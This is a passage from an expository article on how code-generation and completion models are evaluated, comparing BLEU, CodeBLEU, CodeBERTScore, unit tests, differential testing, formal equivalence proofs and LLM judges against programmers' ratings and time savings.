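If one model is right on 70% of items and another on 30%, their expected BLEU scores are 0.47 and 0.43. With 500 items each, that gap is about 2.5 times the standard error, so BLEU ranks the models correctly about 99% of the time. If the models are right on 50% and 45% of items, the expected gap is only 0.005, and BLEU ranks them correctly about 62% of the time. Separating those two models reliably would take many thousands of items.

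This works only if both models' correct outputs resemble the references to the same degree, and so do their wrong ones. In general, the expected score of a model is:

$$\text{expected BLEU} = b_w + p\,(b_c - b_w) + s$$

Here p is the share of outputs that are correct, and b_c and b_w are the typical scores of correct and wrong outputs. The model's style shift, s, is how far its outputs score above or below other outputs of the same quality because of their style. If the model that is right 70% of the time has a style shift of −0.05, its expected BLEU is 0.42, below the 0.43 of the much weaker model. Adding items to the benchmark reduces the random error but doesn't change s, so it would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

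### Comparing BLEU with programmers' ratings

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) tested how well several metrics rank models. Its main dataset was CoNaLa, a collection of Stack Overflow questions with Python answers, usually one line long. Five models answered 472 questions: a simple baseline, three versions of tranX, and Codex.

Sixteen programmers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave 0 to an irrelevant answer, 1 if it would be easier to write the code from scratch, 2 if the answer needed significant changes but was still useful, 3 if it needed slight changes, and 4 if it solved the problem. This scale measures usefulness more than correctness, although the programmers were reading the answers rather than working with them. Each answer received about 4.5 ratings on average, which the researchers combined into one score from 0 to 100.

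| Model | BLEU | ChrF | Programmers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.37 | 17.51 | 8.74 |
| tranX | 28.58 | 28.30 | 26.69 |
| tranX with extra training data | 31.48 | 31.14 | 35.22 |
| The same, choosing the best of several answers | 33.14 | 32.67 | 40.10 |
| Codex | 33.04 | 42.84 | 59.85 |

BLEU ranks the first four models in the same order as the programmers did. It fails on Codex, which the programmers rated almost 20 points higher than the best version of tranX even though their BLEU scores were practically the same. ChrF, which compares runs of one to six characters instead of tokens, ranks all five in the programmers' order.

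One of the baseline's answers helps explain why a BLEU score is hard to interpret. The task was to join the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`, and the correct answer was `''.join(['a','b','c'])`. The baseline wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which doesn't join anything and gets one of the letters wrong. It still scored 48 because most of its brackets, quotation marks and letters also occur in the reference. A model that is perfect half the time and scores 0 on the rest would be far more helpful than one that always gives answers like this, but Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that both could average 50.

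Five models make only ten pairs, which is too few to work out how large a gap in BLEU must be to be meaningful. The researchers therefore created synthetic models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers, either swapping its worst-rated answers for the best-rated ones from other models or doing the reverse. This gave them about 80 models and 3,321 pairs.

For each pair of models, the researchers used the paired bootstrap, which draws 472 questions at random, with repeats allowed, and compares the two models on that draw. After 1,000 draws, a difference counts as significant if the same model is ahead in at least 95% of them. They did this once with the metric and once with the programmers' ratings. They counted a disagreement if only one showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

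| Gap between the two models | Pairs (BLEU) | Disagreement (BLEU) | Pairs (ChrF) | Disagreement (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | 427 | 85.5% | 218 | 64.7% |
| Significant, under 2 points | 187 | 2.7% | 248 | 5.2% |
| Significant, 2 to 5 points | 747 | 15.1% | 627 | 16.2% |
| Significant, 5 to 10 points | 890 | 12.0% | 923 | 2.8% |
| Significant, 10 points or more | 1,070 | 0.6% | 1,305 | 0% |
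| All pairs | 3,321 | 17.95% | 3,321 | 8.49% |

In about 60% of BLEU's disagreements with the programmers, the ratings differed significantly between two models but the BLEU scores did not (first row). A tie in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good, as the Codex case also suggests.

However, the way the researchers made the synthetic models probably inflates that row. Suppose they improved 1% of a model's answers, or five out of 472. Each new answer has a higher rating than the one it replaced, so the improved model is ahead in every draw that includes at least one of the five questions, which is more than 99% of draws. The ratings would then show a significant difference even though the two models are almost identical. BLEU might rise on some of the five and fall on others, and so show no significant difference. Models built by different teams would differ on many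 more answers, in both directions, so the ratings would more often show no significant difference either.

The other rows are more useful to someone reading a paper that reports a gain in BLEU. A separate count, which doesn't depend on the ratings, gives the share of BLEU gaps that could be due to the choice of questions. Of the pairs less than 2 points apart, 67% showed no significant difference. That share fell to 5% for gaps between 2 and 5 points and to zero for gaps above 5. The researchers therefore recommend a significance test for any gap below 5 points, and note that papers have often claimed progress on such gaps without one.

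A significant gap in scores can still be misleading. For pairs that were 5 to 10 points apart, BLEU disagreed with the programmers 12% of the time, and it was reliable only when the gap exceeded 10 points. The paper's general advice, that a gap of at least 5 points is needed on CoNaLa, works for ChrF, but BLEU needs a larger gap.

The second dataset, Hearthstone, is harder for all the metrics. Each of its 66 test items requires a Python class that describes a card from a computer game, and most of the text is the same from one class to the next. The researchers left out Codex because it reproduced the reference answers from memory, leaving only two models. Their BLEU scores, 74.5 and 69.2, differed significantly, but their ratings from four programmers, 68.2 and 65.5, did not.

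For pairs of synthetic Hearthstone models, the programmers' ratings disagreed with BLEU on 45.1% of pairs and with ChrF on 28.3%. Even when the BLEU gap was significant and larger than 4 points, BLEU and the ratings disagreed on 27% of pairs. All the synthetic models came from the same two originals, so the 5-point gap that the programmers didn't recognise probably recurred in many of the pairs. The 45.1% is therefore based on much less evidence than 435 independent pairs would provide.

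Evtikhiev and Sokolov's results apply only to comparisons between models. They did not measure how well BLEU measures the quality of single answers, because earlier work on translation had found that this takes at least 15 ratings per answer.

### Where rankings go wrong

A difference in style could explain why Codex and tranX tie on BLEU even though programmers rated Codex 20 points higher. The three versions of tranX trained on CoNaLa, so they could learn how its answers are usually written, while Codex saw only three examples. If Codex's correct answers were worded less like the references, its BLEU score would understate its quality.

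The effect is larger in a study of computational notebooks, documents in which data scientists write code in short cells and see the output below each one. In *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models the preceding cells and a description, and asked for the next cell. They counted a cell as correct if it produced the same output as the original. All eight models in the table except Codex had further training on about 119,000 examples from notebooks.

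| Model | BLEU | Exact match | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 6.2% | 31.6% |
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| PyMT5 | 25.7 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 25.1 | 3.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 9.2 | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| GPT-neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 9.1 | 0.4% | 13.3% |
| Codex | 3.9 | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-neo, 125 million parameters | 3.4 | 0.0% | 1.5% |

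Codex ranks second by correct output but second to last by BLEU. CodeGPT's BLEU score is nearly seven times that of Codex, but it produces the right output less than half as often. The researchers don't explain why Codex's BLEU score was so low. Codex may have used different functions or names, or kept writing after the answer was complete, which would lower every n-gram precision. In either case, the score depends more on whether a model was trained on notebooks than on whether its code worked.

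A model can also score well by writing code that looks right but doesn't work. *CONCUR* (2026) tested 23 models on 115 tasks that required Java programs with several threads running at once. A program passed if it compiled and a checking tool found no fault in any order of execution that it explored. For the surface score, *CONCUR* used only the two structural parts of CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of the code. The three models with the most passing programs also had the three highest CodeBLEU scores. Further down the ranking, a small model called Zephyr solved 4 tasks and scored 0.53, while a version of Llama 3.3 ten times its size solved 57 and scored 0.51. Nearly all of Zephyr's failures were compilation errors. A missing import or a misplaced bracket stops a program from compiling but may leave most of its structure intact.

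### Ranking models on code completion

A model has less freedom when it completes code than when it writes code from a description. The surrounding code shows the variable names and the developer's style, and the model can copy both. This should reduce the style shift, so surface scores should rank models more accurately on completion than on the tasks above, especially for short gaps.

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this with recent models. It has 1,800 completion items in six programming languages. Language models wrote the items, following patterns that the researchers had found in more than a billion interactions with a completion tool, and people then reviewed them. The completions average nearly 12 lines, and hidden tests check whether they work. The paper doesn't report BLEU, but it does report two other surface scores. One is the share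 of completions whose first line matches the reference exactly, and the other measures how many tokens the completion and the reference share. The last two columns below are averages over the six languages, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Pass@1 | First line matches | Token similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 45.6% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 53.3% | 0.69 |
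| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 41.1% | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 42.6% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.6% | 34.7% | 0.44 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 36.3% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 28.2% | 37.2% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 33.2% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.0% | 36.8% | 0.37 |

Both surface scores separate the strongest models from the weakest fairly well, but they are unreliable for comparing models that are close together. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have nearly the same pass rate on the tests, but DeepSeek scores almost 8 points higher on first-line matches. Llama 4 Maverick has higher token similarity than GPT-5.5 in all six languages but passes the tests less often overall. On items with complicated syntax, DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 match the first line about equally often (54% and 53%), but DeepSeek passes the tests on 32% of these items and GPT-5.5 on 51%.

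Style may again explain part of this. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references, so a newer DeepSeek model might resemble a third of them for reasons unrelated to quality. Kumarappan and colleagues found no significant sign that models did better on items from their own family, but they checked this with test results, and a shared style would affect those much less than it affects similarity scores.

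A rank correlation puts these results on one scale. It is 1 if two measures rank the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The values below are calculated from the published scores. The last row uses Erfanian and colleagues' results for six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

| Task | Surface score | Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line answers to questions | BLEU | Programmers' ratings | 5 | 0.90 |
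| Notebook cells | BLEU | Correct output | 8 | 0.40 |
| Java programs with several threads | CodeBLEU, structural parts | Compiling and passing the checking tool | 23 | 0.64 |
| Completion, several model families | First line matches | Hidden tests | 9 | 0.77 |
| Completion, several model families | Token similarity | Hidden tests | 9 | 0.75 |
| Completion, one model family | Exact match | Running without an error | 6 | 1.00 |

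Most of these values are rough because there are so few models. The 95% interval for the 0.77, for example, runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.90 also overstates the agreement, because a rank correlation counts the mistake about Codex as a swap of two adjacent models, even though they are 20 points apart. The pattern still fits the style shift, since agreement is perfect for six models that differ mainly in size and worst where one model had no training on the kind of code in the references.

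None of these results compares BLEU with tests on single-line completions by different families of models, the setting where researchers would most like to rely on BLEU. The CoNaLa answers are about a line long but have no surrounding code, while the completions in *DevBench* have surrounding code but are much longer.

Even for short completions, surface scores can mislead in comparisons of a model before and after further training, because training can change the model's style as well as its ability. In the HumanEval-Infilling results above, further training raised DiffuCoder's exact match on single lines by 5 points but its pass rate by only 1 point. The other 4 points came from a drop in the share of lines that passed the tests but were worded differently from the reference. A developer might well prefer the usual wording, but exact match alone would greatly overstate the gain in correctness.

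## Can an automatic method recognise equivalent code?

Exact match rejects `return items.isEmpty();` because it compares text. A method that compared what the two versions do could accept it, but no method can recognise equivalence for every pair of programs. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites the theorem that implies this limit, which H. G. Rice published in 1953.

The argument is short. Suppose the developer wrote `return 0` and the model wrote this:

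```python
run(program)
return 0
```

If `program` has no other effects, the two versions behave the same if `program` eventually stops and differently if it runs forever. A procedure that always recognised equivalence could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

No automatic method can correctly decide whether two pieces of code are equivalent in every case, but a method can settle many pairs and return "unknown" for the rest. Most single lines contain no loop, which makes them much easier to compare than whole programs. However, a line can call any function in the project, and that function can contain any code.

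### Rewriting the texts before comparing them

The easiest improvement on exact match is to remove differences that never affect what the code does. A normaliser parses the completion and the reference and prints both in one fixed layout, which removes comments, extra spaces and redundant brackets. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, prepared short Python programs this way so that each pair would differ only in the changes under study. A normaliser would have found all three equivalent completions in the T5 sample that Ciniselli and colleagues read by hand, because each differed from the reference only in its brackets.

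It would not accept completion A without a rule that rewrites `items.size() == 0` as `items.isEmpty()`, and that rule is safe only if the two expressions give the same result for the class that `items` belongs to. Each rule covers one kind of rewording, so a normaliser misses many equivalent completions, but it rarely accepts wrong code. It would reject B, which still differs from the reference after reprinting, and C, which doesn't parse. Rules about names need the most care. If a normaliser replaced every name with the same placeholder, a completion that used `orders` where the developer used `items` would count as a match.

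A benchmark can also list several acceptable answers, as BLEU's inventors did for translation. In *VISION*, Mathur, Yager and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that turns spoken or typed requests into Python commands for X-ray instruments. When they had several right answers to a request, they accepted an exact match with any of them. But in one example, two models wrote loops that would have taken the right measurements but matched none of the references. The loops differed from the references in the name of the loop variable (`theta` or `th` instead of `angle`), the spaces around a plus sign, and whether an argument was written as `exposure_time=0.5` or just `0.5`.

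Ten independent choices between two equivalent forms give 1,024 different texts, and a loop variable can have any name. Listing the accepted completions is more practical for a short line, but whoever writes the list has to anticipate alternatives such as `isEmpty()`.

### CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU

CodeBLEU combines BLEU with three scores designed for code. Mathur and colleagues gave each of the four parts a weight of 0.25:

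$$\text{CodeBLEU} = 0.25\,(\text{BLEU} + \text{weighted BLEU} + \text{tree match} + \text{data-flow match})$$

Weighted BLEU gives keywords such as `return` more weight than other tokens, usually five times as much. The tree match parses the reference and the completion into syntax trees, then measures the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the completion. The data-flow match does the same for links between variables and the values they come from. In `total = price * 2`, for example, a link runs from `price` to `total`.

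Data-flow matching can recognise equivalent code that is written differently. In the example with the loops, all the versions did the same thing, but the n-gram match was 0.56 against one reference and 0.06 against another. The data-flow match was 1.00 against both. The tree match fell from 1.00 to 0.60, apparently because only one of the two references passed `exposure_time` by name. CodeBLEU doesn't use the function's definition, so it can't detect that both forms pass the same value.

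The data-flow match is often undefined for a single line of code. `return items.size() == 0;` assigns no variable, so there are no links to count and the share is 0 divided by 0. A quarter of the CodeBLEU score then depends on a programming convention. A perfect completion gets 1.00 if the missing part counts as 1, but only 0.75 if it counts as 0. The software package that Mathur and colleagues used warns against the data-flow score in such cases, and they left CodeBLEU out for the requests that needed only a line or two of code.

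The other parts favour B over A. B shares more n-grams with the reference, and its tree has the same shape because both compare a method call with a number. If the tree match ignores the leaves, where a parser puts names and operators, B matches perfectly. It is therefore unsurprising that, in *CONCUR*, a model whose Java rarely compiled could score as well on the structural parts as a much better model.

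CrystalBLEU addresses a different weakness, which is that almost any two Java programs share sequences such as `) ;`, and these raise the BLEU of unrelated code. It leaves the most frequent n-grams out of the count (50 in Naik's study). This lowers the score of unrelated code, but it can also lower the score of a rewording, because much of what A shares with its reference is common punctuation. When Naik compared ten models on two sets of short Python problems, 48% of pairwise comparisons between the models' answers were ties on CrystalBLEU, against 17% on BLEU.

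Eghbali and Pradel, who proposed CrystalBLEU, also proposed testing such scores by dividing the average for equivalent pairs by the average for non-equivalent pairs. Naik avoids this ratio because it is easy to inflate. If every equivalent pair scored 0.8 and every other pair 0.4, the ratio would be 2. Squaring all the scores would double the ratio to 4 without changing the ranking of the pairs.

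Neither variant was clearly better than BLEU in Naik's data. On the Python problems in the MBPP benchmark, the rank correlation between a model's average score and its pass rate is 0.93 for CodeBLEU and 0.90 for BLEU, calculated from the published results. Both variants showed fewer significant differences between models than BLEU did.

### Scores from a trained model

CodeBERTScore measures how similar tokens are instead of whether they are identical. A language model called CodeBERT turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and the code around it. Each token in the completion is then paired with the most similar token in the reference, and the average similarity is the precision, P. Pairing each reference token with the most similar completion token gives the recall, R, in the same way. The usual form of the score is 2PR/(P + R).

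This could in principle help with A, since `isEmpty` and `size` occur in similar places, but so do `==` and `!=`. CodeBERTScore also leaves punctuation out of its averages. If operators count as punctuation, the only difference it measures between B and the reference is the small effect of `!=` on the numbers for neighbouring tokens.

Across Naik's ten models, an output's CodeBERTScore had a correlation of 0.16 with whether it passed its tests, slightly lower than edit similarity's 0.19. CodeBERTScore correlated much more strongly with edit similarity (Kendall rank correlation 0.72), so it mostly measures textual resemblance. It also gives high scores to almost everything. On MBPP, WizardCoder passed the tests on 1% of the problems and CodeGemma on 49%, but both had an average CodeBERTScore of 0.75.

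Researchers can also train a model to recognise equivalent programs. Hooda and colleagues tested four such detectors, which give a distance near 0 for programs they treat as equivalent and near 1 for unrelated ones. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro design 20 ways to rewrite Python code without changing its behaviour, then searched for the combination that misled each detector most, keeping only rewritten programs that still passed the original's tests. The average distance between original and rewritten programs rose to 0.95 for a detector based on CodeBERT and 0.80 for one based on the newer EmbeddingGemma. The same kind of search using an earlier set of simpler changes, such as renaming variables, had reached only 0.24 and 0.29.

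These are worst cases, since no developer would write most of that code and a completion model is unlikely to generate it. But the experiment shows that the detectors rely heavily on how code looks, so a low similarity score is weak evidence that two programs behave differently.

### Running the tests

Running the code avoids the problem of wording. The benchmark inserts the completion into the file and runs the project's unit tests, which compare the results with the expected ones. A passes. B fails if a test checks the result of the method, and C fails because the file doesn't compile.

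Running a completion to test it is much harder than running a whole function in a self-contained exercise. `return items.isEmpty();` can't run without the method around it, and the method may need the rest of the project. Someone has to install the right version of every library, get the project to build, and supply whatever else the code expects, such as a database. The commands in the study by Mathur and colleagues move motors and trigger detectors, so testing them safely requires simulated instruments, which the researchers were still developing.

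Even a working set-up for running tests can give wrong results. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reused an earlier study's test-running program and found that many correct solutions failed on a busy computer. The time limit included each process's start-up time, and the program sometimes checked for a result before it had arrived.

Many lines in ordinary projects also have no test that would detect an error. Either no test runs the line, or the tests run it without the inputs that would reveal the error, as in the earlier example of `n >= 0` in place of `n > 0`. When Saghatchian and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into short programs, they had to discard changes to code that the tests never ran, because the tests couldn't confirm that anything had changed.

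Larger test suites can catch incorrect code that smaller ones miss. In 2023, the EvalPlus project generated extra inputs for HumanEval, the problems that Chen and colleagues had used to test Codex. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-DITING*, report that this raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. EvalPlus found solutions that the original tests had wrongly accepted. Larger suites can also contain errors, so Yang and colleagues reread the solutions that passed the old tests but failed the new ones, in case the new tests were wrong.

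Farrag's 2026 audit of a published collection of paired correct and buggy programs found that the problem persisted. For the MBPP problems, the checking code defined its tests but never called them, so a program could pass without any test running. Farrag rechecked the collection with the strongest public tests available, but later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. In one case, the reference solution behind the stronger tests had the same defect as the program it was supposed to check.

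### Comparing behaviour with the reference

Unit tests need expected results, which someone has to write. Differential testing uses the reference's results instead. A program generates many inputs, runs the reference and the completion on each one, and compares the results. For the Java line, the inputs would be lists of various lengths. A gives the same result as the reference on all of them, and B gives a different result on the first.

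If two versions differ on a share q of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that n random inputs reveal no difference is:

$$P(\text{no difference found}) = (1 - q)^n$$

If a random input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a difference between two pieces of code, testing with 1,000 random inputs will miss the difference 37% of the time, and testing with 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time. Random testing would almost certainly miss a difference that appears only for one particular 32-bit number.

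Agreement on well-chosen inputs can still be strong evidence. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, collected pairs of programs for the same sequence of whole numbers and kept those that agreed on 207 inputs: every number from 0 to 200 and six larger ones up to 5,001. They drew 200 of the remaining pairs at random and proved each pair equivalent. They had excluded programs with a search operator that stops searching after 1,000 steps, because such a program can agree with a correct one on many inputs before giving a wrong answer.

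Generating inputs for a code fragment is itself difficult. A line's inputs include every variable it uses, and these may be objects that only a running program can create. The test also has to compare side effects, such as a changed list or a file written to disk.

A formal checker can prove that two versions behave the same for all inputs. It translates both into logic and uses a program called a solver to search for an input that makes them differ. For A, it needs a definition of `isEmpty()` as a size of 0, which makes the two conditions identical. For B, it would return the empty list as a counterexample. The result depends on the definition of `isEmpty()` being accurate, and for a custom class the checker would also have to analyse the class.

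Formal checkers can confirm that two pieces of code are equivalent even when no surface score would suggest it. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a superoptimiser, a tool that searches for faster machine code and proves that it does the same job. The superoptimiser replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a binary number with a single processor instruction. Loops are the main obstacle to such proofs, because the checker needs a statement that stays true on every pass. Alive2, which checks compiler optimisations, avoids needing such a statement by following each loop for a limited number of passes, so it can miss a difference that appears only later.

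Language models can now write some of these proofs. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar symbols. To prove a pair equivalent, a model matched up pieces of the two programs and stated what was true before and after each piece. A checker then verified the statements and the links between them. It accepted 56% of the first attempts and 80% after the models saw its error reports. GPT-6.1-Sol proved 94% of the pairs on its first attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 55% to 98% with feedback.

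The same models gave the right verdict 91% of the time when they argued in prose, but a right verdict could rest on a false step. The two programs in one pair drew the same image but reset their variables at different moments. Opus 5.5 correctly called them equivalent, but claimed that certain variables were equal at a point where a variable could be 0 in one program and 5 in the other. When the models judged individual steps of their own proofs, they accepted 6.6% of the steps that the solver refuted.

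Lin and Chen got much worse results. None of their six models proved more than 3 of the 200 pairs equivalent, while a few standard automatic proof techniques proved 21. The models had one attempt and no feedback, and GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus 5.5 were not among them. One program in each pair came from an automated search and looked nothing like code that people write. Most single-line completions would need far simpler proofs, but describing the libraries and the rest of the project in logic would probably be harder than the proofs themselves.

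### Asking a language model

An LLM judge reads the code and gives a verdict without running or proving anything, so it is much easier to use on fragments. The prompt can include the completion, the surrounding file and the reference, and nobody has to build the project. *CODE-DITING* compared judges on 2,952 Python solutions whose correctness the researchers had established mainly by running tests. The judges were given only the problem description and the code.

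DeepSeek-R1 was right 83.4% of the time on average across three benchmarks, and GPT-4o 79.5%. CODE-DITING, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's judgments, reached 80.6% by taking a majority vote over seven answers. Always giving the more common answer on each benchmark would have scored 67%. R1's accuracy was 92.5% on HumanEval but 74.8% on BigCodeBench, whose tasks call many different libraries, as real projects do.

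Newer judges do better, at least on short programs. *SCRBench* contains Python functions that the researchers altered with one to five small changes. One type of change flips comparisons, so that `==` becomes `!=`, which is the error in completion B. When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-235B gave the right verdict on 99.7% of pairs, GPT-OSS-120B on 98.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B on only 67.9%. Without that request, Qwen3-235B fell to between 86% and 88%. None of the changes replaced one library call with another, so the benchmark doesn't include a case like completion A.

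The pairs in *EquiBench*, from early 2025, are harder, and some programs run to hundreds of lines. The best of the 17 models tested, o3-mini, scored 78.0%. It rejected working code much more often than it accepted faulty code, and other judges have shown the same tendency.

| Judge | Material | Accepts equivalent or correct code | Rejects different or buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Graphics-processor programs restructured by a compiler | 27.5% | 90.5% |
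| o3-mini | Short assembly programs | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Short Python functions with one to five changes | 11.6% | 99.3% |
| Average of six models from 2026 | Short Python and Java programs, checked against a written requirement | 96.3% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1-nano's bias was partly due to the prompt, which included one worked example with the answer "no". Without the example, the model recognised 31% of the equivalent pairs.

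The last row comes from Farrag, who used small, current models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had tested older models with the same kinds of prompt on the same benchmarks and found that they often rejected correct code, especially when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag calculates that, with that longer prompt, the older models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The six newer models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring, but only 5.9% once Farrag had corrected the labels and counted each program once. Much of the apparent excess strictness was therefore due to flaws in the benchmark. When the newer models gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of correct programs and accepted 1.0% of buggy ones.

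Averages like these hide large differences between judges. Farrag cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware-description code and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, depending on the model.

Some evaluations have a judge choose between two answers instead of deciding whether one is correct. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, which compared 26 judges on pairs of one good and one bad answer. A judge that is too strict with every answer can still choose the better one, so a high score on such a test doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts on single completions.

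Suppose a benchmark uses a judge with the error rates in the last row to check 1,000 completions that failed exact match. If 500 are equivalent, the judge accepts about 482 of those and 5 of the others, so 99% of its acceptances are right. If only 30 are equivalent, it accepts about 29 of those and 10 of the others, so a quarter of its acceptances are wrong. The judge's acceptances are therefore more reliable for a strong model's completions than for a weak model's. However, these error rates come from self-contained programs with planted bugs, and a model's own mistakes inside a large project may be harder to spot.

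The prompt also determines what the judge assesses. The judge assesses equivalence if it is given the reference and has to compare what the two pieces of code do, and correctness if it is given a description of the task. An ordinary line of code rarely comes with a description, however, so the judge would have to guess the developer's intention from the surrounding file.

### What an acceptance establishes

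| Method | A: `isEmpty()` | B: opposite meaning | C: unfinished | What an acceptance or high score establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised exact match | Rejects, unless it has a rule for `isEmpty()` | Rejects | Rejects | Equivalence, if every rule is sound |
| Several references | Accepts, if the list includes it | Rejects | Rejects | Equivalence, if every listed answer is equivalent |
| CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU | Scores below B | Scores above A | Gives partial credit | Resemblance |
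| CodeBERTScore | Probably scores high | Probably scores high | Probably scores high | Resemblance |
| Unit tests | Accepts | Rejects, if a test checks the result | Rejects | Correctness on the tested inputs |
| Differential testing | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Equivalence on the inputs tried |
| Formal proof | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Equivalence, under the assumptions of the proof |
| LLM judge | Usually accepts | Usually rejects | Usually rejects | A fallible opinion on equivalence or correctness, depending on the prompt |

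The table assumes that the developer's line is correct. That line is wrong in the earlier `hasItems` example, so good unit tests would accept B and reject A, while differential testing and a formal proof would do the reverse. Both results are valid because unit tests measure correctness and the other two methods measure equivalence. A benchmark that keeps only items whose reference passes the tests would drop this example, so the disagreement would not appear in its results.

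## How useful is a completion that is wrong but nearly right?

Unit tests reject both B and C, but a developer could accept either one, correct it, and still finish sooner than by typing the whole line. For a completion that the developer accepts, the time saved is:

$$\text{time saved} = T_{\text{type}} - (T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{accept}} + T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{fix}})$$

T_type is the time needed to write the code without help. The terms in brackets are the times needed to read the completion, accept it, find any errors and fix them. A developer who rejects the completion loses the reading time and still has to type the line.

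Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, combined both outcomes in a similar account. If p is the probability that the developer accepts, showing a completion saves time on average only if:

$$p > \frac{T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{wait}}}{T_{\text{write}} - T_{\text{edit}}}$$

T_wait is the time the developer waits for the completion to appear, T_edit is the time spent editing it after accepting it, and T_write is the time spent writing the code after rejecting it. If checking takes 2 seconds, writing 6 and editing 1, and there is no wait, the developer has to accept more than 40% of completions to save time.

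The researchers wanted to use this rule to decide when GitHub's Copilot should display a suggestion, but they couldn't estimate most of the terms. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of its variation, hardly better than always guessing the median, and they expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. They therefore used only the probability of acceptance. Surface scores such as BLEU and exact match are based on even less information.

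### Repairing a line of Java

Suppose a developer types 5 characters a second, takes 2 seconds to read and accept a completion, and takes another 2 seconds to move the cursor back to an error in the middle of the line. The reference has 25 characters, so typing it unaided takes 5 seconds.

| Completion | Work after accepting | Total time | Time saved | Edit similarity (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
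| A: `return items.isEmpty();` | None | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 0.60 |
| C: `return items.size()` | Type six characters at the end | 3.2 s | 1.8 s | 0.76 |
| B: `return items.size() != 0;` | Notice the fault, go back, change one character | 4.2 s | 0.8 s | 0.96 |

Edit similarity ranks the three completions in the opposite order to the time they save. The speeds are invented, and a developer who could reach the operator in less than a second would repair B faster than C. These repair times also assume that the developer notices the fault. C is visibly unfinished and the editor will mark it as an error, but a developer can miss the fault in B because it compiles and looks like a normal line of Java.

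If the developer misses the fault in B and later spends five minutes tracking it down, they lose nearly 300 seconds. Missing it about once in 370 times would cancel the average saving of 0.8 seconds. Edit distance measures part of T_fix and none of T_find.

### How long it takes to find a small fault

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three Python functions that Codex had written with mistakes. The programmers had ten minutes for each function and could run unit tests at any time. One function converted a number to base 7 and would pass the tests once a single `0` was deleted. Another needed two small changes. The third had the right overall logic but many syntax errors, including keywords that Python doesn't have.

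Each of the 30 programmers tried to repair one of the functions with no further help, and 21 of them (70%) ran out of time. Only 11 had the function with many errors, so at least 10 of the other 19 failed to finish a repair that needed only a few characters. The programmers in this group pressed an average of 280 keys.

The other two conditions tested whether highlighting suspicious code would help. In one, the editor highlighted the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when repairing the same function. The share of programmers who ran out of time fell to 44%, and the average number of characters they added fell from 149 to 92. The average time fell from 9.3 to 8.6 minutes, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. In the other condition, the editor highlighted tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, which worked no better than no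 highlighting.

The first kind of highlighting shows programmers where to look but not what to write, so the improvement suggests that they had spent much of their effort finding the faults. A real tool couldn't copy this method directly, because it would have to predict the edits for code that nobody had repaired yet.

Some repairs passed the tests but were incomplete. Deleting the `0` from the base 7 function left a mistake in one case that the tests didn't cover, and 8 of the 30 programmers submitted code with that mistake.

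These times are much longer than we should expect for a single line. The programmers had to understand an unfamiliar problem and someone else's solution, while a developer in the middle of a method usually knows what the next line should do. More than half of the programmers had also never used an AI completion tool.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) measured checking time in more ordinary use. Twenty-one programmers worked on coding tasks with Copilot for up to 20 minutes, then watched a recording and labeled what they had been doing at each moment. Checking suggestions took 22% of the session on average, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34%.

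The programmers did some of their checking after accepting a suggestion. They later edited 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting, and 53% of those they had accepted intending to check later. Counting the checks after acceptance raised the average checking time from 4 to 7 seconds for the first group of suggestions and from 3 to 15 seconds for the second.

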